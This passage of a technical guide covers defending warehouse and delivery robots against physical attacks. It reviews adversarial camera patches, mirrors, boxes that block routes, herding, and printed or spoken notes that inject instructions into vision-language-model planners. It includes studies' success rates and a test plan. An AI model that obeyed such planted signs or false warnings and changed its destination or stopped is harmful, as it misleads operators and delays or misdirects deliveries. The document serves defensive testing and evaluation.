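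$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n - p + 1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1$$

In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a square patch that covers 2% of the area is about 32 pixels wide. With six mask positions in each direction, the stride $s$ is 33 pixels and the mask width $m$ is 64 pixels, which gives 36 masks.

The proof's only condition is that the network labels the unattacked image correctly under every possible pair of these masks. Suppose the image shows a pallet, the condition holds, and an attacker adds a patch.

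1. The program covers the image with each of the 36 masks in turn and records 36 labels. At least one mask hides the whole patch, so at least one label is "pallet".
2. If all 36 labels agree, they must all be "pallet", and the program returns that answer.
3. If they disagree, the program takes each mask whose label differs from the most common one, leaves it in place and adds each of the 36 masks as a second mask.
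4. If the first mask hides the patch, all 36 new labels are "pallet". They agree, and the program accepts the answer.
5. If the first mask doesn't hide the patch, one of the second masks does, and that label is "pallet". The 36 labels can therefore never agree on a wrong answer. If they disagree, the program rejects this first mask and tries the next.
6. If the program rejects every mask with a minority label, it returns the most common label. This must be "pallet", because otherwise the mask that hides the patch would have had a minority label, and step 4 would have accepted it.

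PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly without an attack. For 62.1% of the photographs, its proof guarantees the correct label against any square patch covering up to 2% of the image. The proof doesn't cover the rest, although many attacks on them would also fail. Checking whether the guarantee applies to an image requires knowing its correct label, so the 62.1% is an estimate from labelled test photographs, and a robot can't check the guarantee for an image it has just taken.

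The size limit causes more trouble in a building than on a set of photographs, because a patch fills more of the image as the robot approaches. With a 90-degree camera, a 30 cm square exceeds 2% of the image when the robot is nearer than about 1.06 m, and an A0 poster does so when it is nearer than about 3.5 m. The proof then no longer applies. Because the masks are square, it fails for the poster even sooner, at about 4.2 m, where the longer side (1.19 m) exceeds the allowed 32 pixels. The robot could reduce the problem by keeping the label it gave an object from farther away, but an attacker could then try to make it store a wrong label early.

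The operator can cover the 30 cm square down to 0.5 m by raising the patch size limit to 9% of the image. With the same 36 positions, each mask is then about 94 pixels wide. Two masks can hide up to 35% of the image, so the network passes the two-mask condition less often.

Small objects fail the condition even at the 2% limit. A pallet 1.2 m wide and 5 m away is about 27 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, and a 64-pixel mask can hide it completely. ImageNet photographs mostly show one large object, so 62.1% is probably far too optimistic for a camera in a warehouse aisle. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the two-mask method to images with several labels, which suits a warehouse better, but the labels don't give the pallet's location.

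PatchCleanser also adds computing time. If the network gives the same label under every mask, an image needs 36 runs of the network instead of one. In the worst case, the second round brings the total to 1,296. An attacker who can't change the label may still slow the robot down by making the labels disagree under as many masks as possible. *PatchCURE* (2023) reduces the computation by combining the masks with networks that look at small areas. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) changes how the network trains on masked images, so that more images meet the condition. The tests of PatchCleanser used labelled photographs, without a moving camera or a navigation run.

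### Looking again from another angle

A robot can move, so it can check a doubtful object from a second position. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense*, trained two networks to do this together. The first combines each new image with a summary of the earlier ones, gives its current answer and updates the summary. The second uses the summary to choose the next viewing angle. In theory, the best choice is the one that most reduces the remaining uncertainty about the answer $y$:

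$$H(y \mid b_{t-1}) - H(y \mid b_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Here $b_{t-1}$ is the summary so far, $o_t$ is the next image, and $H$ measures uncertainty. The training images contained patches of random noise instead of computed patches, to keep the networks from specialising in one kind of attack.

The main test was face recognition with simulated 3D faces and at most four views. The attacks used patches computed to hide a person's identity or imitate someone else's. They succeeded in 89 to 100% of cases without the defence and 0 to 14% with it. The defence also slightly raised accuracy when there was no attack, from 88.9% to 90.5%. The adaptive patches, designed to work across many possible series of movements, succeeded in 22% of attempts to hide an identity and 8% of attempts to imitate one.

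Changing the angle at random helped much less. One attack, designed to work from views up to 15 degrees to either side, still succeeded in 77% of cases when an ordinary network combined several randomly chosen views. Most of the protection therefore came from combining earlier views with a learned choice of the next one.

The effect was smaller in simulated road scenes with patches on billboards. The detection score fell from 46.6% to between 31% and 34% under attack, and the defence raised it to about 39%, recovering roughly half the loss.

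Yang and colleagues continued this work with reinforcement learning, which allows up to 16 views and doesn't need a differentiable renderer. They also tested stronger adaptive attacks, including one that computed directions through the whole series of views. The most successful of these hid a face in 14% of cases, compared with 22% for the 2024 version. On the simulated objects from the filter comparison, the adaptive patch succeeded in 29% of cases. That is about half its success rate against the best purely passive defence, counting only those where the adaptive attack beat the ordinary one. The camouflage mosaic on the simulated car had almost no effect, with a detection score of 82.9%.

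Wang and colleagues list the 2024 method as a defence for navigation, but its tests had no route or destination, and the program only changed the viewing angle. A robot in a building has to drive to get a new angle. To view a poster 3 m ahead from 15 degrees to one side, it must move 80 cm sideways, but a robot 60 cm wide in the middle of a 2 m corridor has only 70 cm on each side. The extra views also take time, so an attacker could delay the robot by putting up several suspicious-looking objects for it to check.

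Ordinary driving already provides some of the benefit of active looking. The patch by Chen and colleagues hid a TV monitor in 98% of single views, but the robot still found the monitor on 60% of trips. A test of active looking would have to show that the robot finds the monitor on more than 60% of trips within the same travel time.

### Adding a second kind of sensor

A poster that fools a camera leaves a laser scanner's readings almost unchanged, so the robot can compare the two. The rule for combining them determines which attacker it stops. If the robot brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker who wants a collision has to fool both, but one who wants a delay needs to fool only one. If it brakes only when both agree, the opposite is true. If the camera wrongly reports obstacles in a share $q_c$ of cases and the laser in a share $q_l$, and their errors are independent,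 the first rule causes a false stop in

$$1 - (1 - q_c)(1 - q_l)$$

of cases. With 5% each, that is almost 10%. The warehouse needs the first rule because of the delivery driver with the poster, and has to accept that it makes the temporary worker's job easier.

The errors are often not independent. Both networks missed Cao and colleagues' dented traffic cone, so the first rule would stop the robot only if raw laser readings counted as a report of an obstacle.

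A mirror can fool both the camera and the laser scanner without any computation. It reflects both visible light and laser pulses, so both sensors detect a corridor that continues. An ultrasonic sensor or a bumper doesn't have this weakness. Coverage also matters, because the level laser scanner described earlier misses an empty pallet. For that object, the robot depends on its camera however good the rule is.

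Depth measurements can show a robot searching for named objects that a printed picture of a door is as flat as the wall, but they don't help much when a patch hides a real door. Patterns can also disturb a depth camera, as the repeated elements in DepthVanish did.

Li and colleagues list the fragility of combined sensors among the problems the field has overlooked. In *NavTrust*, agents that also used depth did better over complete simulated trips, but the tests degraded the images in general ways and did not use changes designed to defeat the combination of sensors.

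### Testing a defence before buying it

If a manufacturer offers the warehouse a filter that removes patches from the camera images, it should use the filter and the network weights to compute two posters, one against the network alone and one against the network with the filter. The operator then repeats the earlier poster test with each poster, with the filter on and off. The runs with the blank and random sheets show how the filter affects the robot when there is no attack. The log should also record whether the filter removed a real object from the image and how long the processing took.

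If the second poster works no better than the first, the operator should ask how long the manufacturer spent computing it and whether the program approximated steps such as blanking. A failed adaptive attack is useful evidence only if someone tried hard to make it work. The same questions apply to any other detector in the robot, including one that flags attacked images during place recognition. Filters for written instructions need a separate test, because a sign can mislead a network that reads it correctly.

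The operator can also change the building so that a certified defence covers more of the cart's approach. If notices in the aisles may be no larger than A3, a poster stays within the masks' 32-pixel limit until the cart is about 1.5 m away, compared with 4.2 m for an A0 poster. At 1.5 m/s, that shortens the unprotected part of the approach from 2.8 seconds to 1 second. Staff then have to take down larger sheets, and the operator can test this too by hanging one up and timing how long it stays.

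## Defending the route, the instructions and the motion

Some attacks will get past any filter on the camera images, and a box in a doorway can block the robot without fooling it. The rest of the system therefore needs defences that still work when the robot has misread its surroundings or when the obstacle is real.

### Counting the boxes that cut a robot off

A minimum cut is the smallest number of cells an attacker must block to leave no route from start to goal. In the 7 by 7 grid used earlier, where the only openings in the wall are two one-cell doors, the minimum cut is 2. A third door raises it to 3. A fourth would leave it at 3, because the start cell is on the edge of the map and has only three neighbours, so an attacker can trap the robot with three boxes.

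A program can find the cut, the smallest number of boxes that blocks every route, without trying every combination. By Menger's theorem, this number equals the largest number of routes from start to goal that share no cells in between. A maximum-flow algorithm finds these routes by adding one at a time and rearranging earlier ones where necessary.

On a real map the operator should count boxes instead of cells, because a 90 cm door is 18 cells wide. If a passage has width $W$, the robot needs a gap of at least $w$, and each box is $b$ wide, then evenly spaced boxes close the passage once there are

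$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{W - w}{b + w} \right\rfloor + 1$$

of them. For a 60 cm robot and 40 cm boxes, that is one box for a 90 cm door, two for a 2 m corridor and three for a 3 m aisle. A robot that also requires 20 cm of clearance on each side needs a 1 m gap, so one box closes the corridor and two close the aisle. A larger safety margin makes the robot easier to stop.

The operator then draws the building as a network of rooms and passages, labels each passage with the number of boxes needed to block it, and computes the minimum cut for every regular trip, which is the fewest boxes that would block all its routes. If the minimum cut between receiving and packing is 3, the warehouse worker with two boxes can delay the carts but can't stop them from getting through.

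The cut doesn't measure the length of the delay. In the small grid, a third door at the far left raises the cut to 3, but a box in the middle door still adds 6 moves. Widening the middle door by one cell instead also raises the cut to 3, and a one-cell box there then adds only 2 moves. However, one wide pallet can close both cells of the widened door, which gives the far door an advantage.

### Waiting, rerouting and calling for help

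Spare routes help only if the robot takes them. A robot that meets an obstacle can wait or take a detour, but it doesn't know how long the obstacle will stay. If the detour takes 60 seconds, a simple rule is to wait at most 60 seconds and then leave, which never takes more than twice as long as the best choice. But if a box stays, the robot takes 120 seconds instead of 60, so in a building where someone leaves boxes on purpose it should give up sooner.

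A robot's map can drop old obstacles too soon or keep them too long. If it drops them after 10 to 30 seconds out of view, a box blocking a door disappears from the map while the robot is still on a 60-second detour, and the planner may send the robot back to that door. If obstacles never expire, an attacker can close several doors with one box, because each door stays closed on the map after the box is moved. A separate list of closed passages, with an expiry time somewhat longer than the longest detour, should avoid both problems.

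A blocked robot should call a person after a time limit. If that person needs ten minutes to reach it, an attacker who blocks the robot six times an hour occupies both of them completely. A remote view through the robot's camera makes most calls shorter. The log of calls is also useful, because three calls from the same door in one shift are a good reason to inspect it.

### Filters that limit the motion

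A safety filter sits between the planner and the motors and changes a command only when the command would bring the robot too close to something. Many such filters use control barrier functions, which Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, applied to simulated cruise control and lane keeping. The engineer chooses a function $h$ of the robot's state $x$ that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle minus 30 cm. The filter then allows only commands for which

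$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

where $\alpha$ increases with $h$ and $\alpha(0) = 0$. The robot may approach an obstacle, but more and more slowly, and at $h = 0$ it may not come any closer. Some earlier methods required $dh/dt \ge 0$ everywhere, so the margin could never shrink, even far from any obstacle. Among the permitted commands $u$, the filter picks the one closest to the planner's command $u_{\text{nom}}$:

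$$\min_u \; \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

For a cart that drives straight at a wall at distance $d$, with $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$ and $\gamma = 1$ per second, the condition becomes $v \le d - 0.3$ (in metres and seconds). The cart may drive at up to 1.5 m/s when it is 1.8 m from the wall and 0.5 m/s at 0.8 m, and it must stop at 0.3 m. Following this speed limit down from 1.5 m/s requires braking at 1.5 m/s². A loaded cart that can brake at only 1 m/s² needs $\gamma = 0.67$ and has to start slowing 2.25 m before the stopping point. If the engineer ignores the braking limit when choosing $\gamma$, there may be moments when no command the cart can carry out meets the condition.

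The filter prevents collisions with obstacles that the robot senses, as long as the distances are right. Ames and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint and progress as a soft one, so the filter doesn't prevent delay and can even cause it. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) characterises undesired equilibria and limit cycles, in which a robot comes to rest or goes round in circles without reaching its goal. Suppose the goal lies directly behind a wide box. The planner's command points straight at the box, the filter removes the forward part, and the robot stops. A global planner that finds a way round the box solves this, so a filter shouldn't be a robot's only means of avoiding obstacles.

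Nor does the filter protect against diversion. An attacker who walks close to the robot makes the filter push it away.

Measurement errors affect the filter directly. *Embedded Safe Reactive Navigation for Multirotors Systems using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a drone that avoided a panel placed in its path during flight. The value of $h$ rose again once the panel left the sensor's view, although the panel was still there. The paper also warns that single wrong distances, which are common with stereo cameras, can disrupt the filter. A phantom obstacle from a mirror could therefore make the filter stop a robot, and the filter would not respond to an object that a mirror hides.

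*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) also assumes that the robot detects each obstacle before it comes within a required range, which depends on the speeds of both the robot and the obstacle. A cart moving at 1.5 m/s and a person walking towards it at 1.4 m/s close the gap at 2.9 m/s. The paper acknowledges that someone who steps out from behind a rack violates this assumption, because they first appear well inside the required range.

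Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *OcclusionCBF*, built a filter for this case. It assumes that a moving obstacle may be anywhere the sensors can't see and may move in any direction up to a set speed $\bar v$. For each moment $s$ seconds ahead, the program enlarges every hidden region by

$$\bar v\, s + r$$

where $r$ covers the size of robot and obstacle and some clearance. It then computes a backup manoeuvre and allows only commands that keep this manoeuvre clear of the growing regions. At a blind crossing the robot slows before it can see anyone. In randomised tests against five other methods, the filter had the highest success rate at every obstacle density, and it needs only milliseconds of computing time.

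The guarantee covers only obstacles that move no faster than the assumed speed. If an operator sets that speed to 1.4 m/s, the guarantee does not cover a person running out at 3 m/s. The filter also gives the temporary worker a new way to delay the robot. A stack of boxes beside the aisle creates a blind corner, and the robot will slow down there on every trip.

### Robots that are harder to herd

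The herding attack by Li and colleagues assumes that the target robot moves predictably, so one possible defence is to vary its reaction distance and its turns. The robot could start to avoid people at 0.6 m on one occasion and 1.0 m on another, or sometimes stop and wait. There seems to be no published test of this.

Small random variations probably don't help much. They average out over the 200 or so observations that the attacker collected, and an attacker who watches the robot can correct for each unexpected turn. Any random behaviour also has to stay within the safety filter, or the robot may swerve into a bystander. Limiting how far the robot may leave its route to avoid an object should help more. If the robot is more than 2 m off its route and the same object has stayed within 1 m for ten seconds, it can stop, return to the route or call for help. The attacker can then delay the robot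 but not divert it.

Varying the route makes trips longer on average when there is no attacker, as the small grid shows. Suppose the attacker has one box and hides it just behind one of the two doors. A robot that always tries the middle door first needs 14 moves when the box is there. A robot that picks the middle door 20% of the time and the right-hand door otherwise averages 12.4 moves wherever the attacker puts the box. Without an attacker, though, it averages 10.8 moves, while the robot that always tries the middle door first needs 6. Random routes therefore make sense mainly where the alternatives are nearly equal in length.

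### Taking the text out of the picture

The simplest defence for a robot that reads signs is to hide the text from the model. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) compared this defence with two others. The models received photographs of a tabletop with a printed note in view and had to sort fruit into baskets. The tests used 20 misleading notes, three tabletop layouts and three wordings of the task, with ten runs of each combination. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model followed the note.

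| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 29.4 | 5.0 |
| Standing instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Second query that compares the plan with the task | 4.1 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Software covers all text before the model sees the image | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A harmless note with a friendly greeting never caused the kind of error the attacks aimed for. Notes that claimed authority, such as a false safety rule, worked best, while plain labels never worked. The models followed the notes more often when the task stated the sorting rule, GPT-4o in 32% of runs and Gemini in 41%, presumably because a note could now replace the rule.

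GPT-4o mentioned the note in its reasoning in 35% of runs and obeyed it in 77% of those, while Gemini mentioned it in 52% and obeyed it in 56% of those. A defence can therefore work by making a model less likely to mention the note or less likely to obey it afterwards. The standing instruction helped GPT-4o far less than Gemini, and two of the notes still fooled GPT-4o in every run in which the task stated the rule.

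None of the notes took the defences into account. The defence that covers up text works only if the software finds the text, so an attacker could try handwriting, faint print, a pictogram or a QR code. This defence would also cover nameplates and closure notices, which a delivery robot may need.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, tried to remove only the suspicious text. Their filter, TaCo-Guard, works on photographs from smart glasses in four steps:

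1. Text-recognition software finds each piece of text in the image.
2. A small language model scores each piece from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a malicious instruction.
3. The program blurs every piece that scores above 0.7.
4. The vision-language model receives the blurred image and answers the user's question.

The researchers took more than 200 indoor photographs with printed prompts in view and tested 12 models on six tasks. In the tasks closest to navigation, the attacker wanted the model to name the wrong exit direction or overlook stairs. The table shows how often these attacks succeeded, in per cent, for some of the more vulnerable models.

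| Model | Wrong exit, no filter | Wrong exit, filter | Stairs overlooked, no filter | Stairs overlooked, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100.0 | 11.5 | 100.0 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76.9 | 7.6 | 100.0 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.0 | 0.0 | 88.4 | 7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.5 | 23.0 |

Nearly all the rates are consistent with 26 photographs per task, so 11.5% is probably 3 of 26, and even 0 of 26 is compatible with a true rate of up to 13%. An attack also didn't count as successful if the answer named the wrong exit but attributed it to the sign, although a robot that acted on that answer would still go the wrong way.

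The paper reports neither the false-alarm rate, the share of genuine signs that the filter blurs, nor the delay the filter adds. It describes the loss of useful information as limited but doesn't measure it. Since the score is meant to detect instructions, the filter seems likely to blur a real notice to use another corridor. The researchers also built a detector inside the model that pulls disturbed image features back towards those of the blurred picture. On the exit task, the detector reached exactly the same rates as the filter alone on the two models they tried, and it needs access to the model's weights.

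### Judging what a sign may change

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, measured how defences affect useful signs. Most of their figures come from tests on software that edits photographs on request, where a useful text might be a copyright warning. A filter that removed every embedded instruction blocked all the misleading texts but also all the useful ones. Their own defence calls a model three times, first to list all the text in the image, then to compare it with the user's request and label it helpful or misleading, and finally to make the plan. With this defence on GPT-4o, misleading texts succeeded in 0.7 to 5.3% of cases, depending on the style of the text, and the model followed 81 to 100% of the useful ones. In a physical test, a robot arm with the defence heeded a handwritten note about wet paint that it had previously ignored.

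This requires two extra model calls per decision. If each call takes a second, a cart moving at 0.5 m/s travels another metre before it reacts to a sign.

The useful texts in these tests were warnings and prohibitions, and the misleading ones were odd requests, so they were easy to tell apart by content. But a false notice that a corridor is closed looks just like a true one. When the label is "helpful", the last call follows the sign and leaves out the user's request, so a convincing false warning could do more harm with the defence than without it.

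Liu and colleagues argue that the robot needs rules about what a text in the scene may change. For example, a text might be allowed to change the robot's speed or route but not its destination. They argue that sorting texts into malicious and harmless ones doesn't solve the problem.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) checks a robot's actions with a program outside the language model. Before a trip, the operator confirms a structured mission, for example "carry package P1 from the pharmacy to nurse station 101 before 14:30, through the public corridor, without video". The operator's software signs the mission digitally so that any later change can be detected. During the trip, the model proposes actions, and the program labels each value in them with its source, such as operator, camera or microphone. It rejects any action with an object, place, tool or limit outside the signed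 mission. Each action must also pass a separate safety check.

Suppose the robot's camera picks up a notice that station 101 is closed and packages should go to station 103. The route to 103 is safe, so a safety filter would allow it. The mission check rejects the new destination because it came from the camera. The robot can then ask the operator, who may sign a new mission.

The researchers first constructed 11 physically safe actions that broke the mission. The safety check alone let all 11 through, but the two checks together stopped them all. The researchers then placed misleading text in the input of two language models in 240 trials.

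| Model and attack | Model proposed a forbidden action | Mission check rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, fixed texts | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, texts adapted to its answers | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fixed texts | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, texts adapted to its answers | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |

The design almost guarantees the 109 rejections, since the program compares each action with a list. Errors are more likely in the list. In an early trial, the mission allowed the robot to return to base but left out the condition that its battery must be low, so the check accepted a return that an attacker had prompted. After the researchers added the condition, the check rejected the same action.

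The check refused none of seven legitimate actions, but with so few tests the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 41%. Chepuri and Srivastava didn't measure the delay. They expect to verify the signature once per mission and make only quick comparisons for each action, so waiting for a person to approve a change would probably take far longer than the computing. The experiment used no robot or simulator.

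A mission check also can't stop every misleading sign. A sign can send the robot down a longer but permitted corridor, or make it wait, without breaking any rule. Swapped nameplates can lead the robot to the wrong room even if it passes every check. Comparing sensors would help here, but robots may not do it by default. In *RIPA* (2026), language-model controllers accepted invented sensor summaries every time, including one that falsely reported nearby obstacles in seven of eight directions.

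### When stopping is the attack

A robot that stops whenever it is in doubt gives an attacker a way to stop it at will, because doubt is cheap to create. A robot that carries on when in doubt will sometimes hit something. Let $p$ be the probability that a danger is real, $C_h$ the cost of ignoring a real danger and $C_s$ the cost of a needless stop. Stopping is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{C_s}{C_s + C_h}$$

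For a delivery robot, a needless stop might do 1 unit of harm and a collision with a person 10,000, so it should stop when the probability of a collision reaches 0.01%. Almost any false warning is enough to reach that threshold. For a rescue robot searching a damaged building, a needless stop may do 1,000 units of harm because someone is waiting for help, which raises the threshold to about 9%. It takes a more convincing warning to stop this robot, but it will also drive into more real dangers. These numbers are invented, but they show why one threshold can't suit both robots.

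Changing the robot's standing instructions doesn't resolve this conflict. Steinberg and Gal tested seven sets of instructions, including the two described earlier, against false spoken warnings. The averages below are calculated from their results for the five most effective warnings. "Any disruption" also counts needless calls for help and decisions in which the robot only acknowledged the warning.

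| Standing instruction | Full stops | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the audio | 68% | 72% |
| Act only on registered voices | 58% | 70% |
| Compare the warning with the camera image | 31% | 50% |
| Be cautious, but don't stop fully | 24% | 53% |
| Reason through four steps first | 22% | 42% |
| Treat all audio as unreliable | 12% | 41% |
| React only to three signals within five seconds | 9% | 41% |

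Part of the disruption comes from Qwen3-VL, which often acknowledged audio even without an attack. The instruction about registered voices did little because a transcript doesn't contain the voice. Speaker recognition would have to run before the text reaches the model. The researchers recommend system changes like this over changes to the prompt, but they didn't test any of the system changes.

A better approach is for the robot to slow down when it is unsure instead of stopping. A delivery robot that passes a suspicious object at 0.3 m/s for 5 m loses about 12 seconds compared with driving at 1 m/s. If it stops until someone comes, it may lose ten minutes. Slowing down is also the safer response to a real hazard that the robot has misjudged, as long as an independent laser stop stays active. Full stops can depend on measured distances and a physical stop button, while signs and unverified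 voices only slow the robot or make it ask for confirmation.

Chepuri and Srivastava's program rejects every action if the clock, the records or the signature are unavailable, apart from a few emergency actions that the operator has authorised in advance, such as stopping, returning to a marked safe place or asking for help. In an office building, some deliveries would fail. In a collapsed building without a network, the search could end, so a rescue robot would have to carry the keys and records on board and start with a broader mission, which gives an attacker more permitted actions to exploit. A rescue robot also loses more when software hides text from it, because a note on a door may tell it where people are. But a delivery robot is likely to meet the same attacker every day, so it has a greater need for a limit on how often the same cause can stop it.

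### A test plan for one robot

The robot in this example carries parcels from a loading bay to offices on the same floor. It avoids obstacles with lidar, chooses its route with a vision-language model and has a mission check. The assumed attacker is a visitor who knows the product and its manual, can hang up one A3 sheet, and wants the parcel to go astray or arrive late.

Before the first run, the operator writes a plan that sets the conditions, the number of runs and what counts as a failure. A run fails if the parcel isn't at the right door within twice the median time of the baseline runs, or if a person has to help.

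| Condition | Runs | What hangs on the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | Nothing |
| Harmless object | 60 | An A3 lunch menu, in the place where the attack will hang |
| Attack | 60 | The best of ten misleading texts, chosen on other trips without knowledge of the defence |
| Adaptive attack | 60 | A text and position chosen by someone with the defence's documentation, a copy of its software and three working days |
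| Genuine notice | 20 | An official closure notice that the robot should obey |

The plan also requires that, under each of the two attacks, at most 4 of the 60 runs fail and no parcel goes to the wrong room. The robot must obey at least 19 of the 20 genuine notices, so that it can't pass the test by ignoring all text.

These numbers come from the binomial distribution. If the true failure rate were 15%, the robot would have 4 or fewer failures in 60 runs only about 4% of the time, so a pass is good evidence that the rate is lower. If 5% of parcels went astray, 60 runs with none astray would also be unlikely (4.6%). A robot that fails 2% of the time stays within the failure limit in 99% of tests, but one that fails 5% of the time does so in only 82%. If a short trial before the test suggests a 5% failure rate, the operator should plan 100 runs per condition and allow 8 failures, because a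 robot with that rate would stay within this limit 94% of the time. The operator has to set the number of runs and the limit before seeing any results under attack.

The operator should run the conditions in random order, because the light and the number of people change during the day. The operator clears the robot's memory between runs so that one sheet can't affect the next trip. At five minutes per trip, the 260 runs take about 22 hours of driving.

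Suppose 2 baseline runs fail, 3 with the menu, 4 with the ordinary attack and 11 with the adaptive one, and every delivered parcel reaches the right room. The robot has failed the test. The difference between the menu and the adaptive attack is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, $p \approx 0.04$). The log might show that in 9 of the 11 failures the robot stood in front of the sheet, waiting for the operator to approve a new destination. In that case the mission check worked, and the robot failed because it waited. The manufacturer could let the robot continue with its original mission if nobody answers within 30 seconds. The operator would then repeat all the runs with a newly designed adaptive attack, because the old sheet relied on the robot waiting indefinitely.
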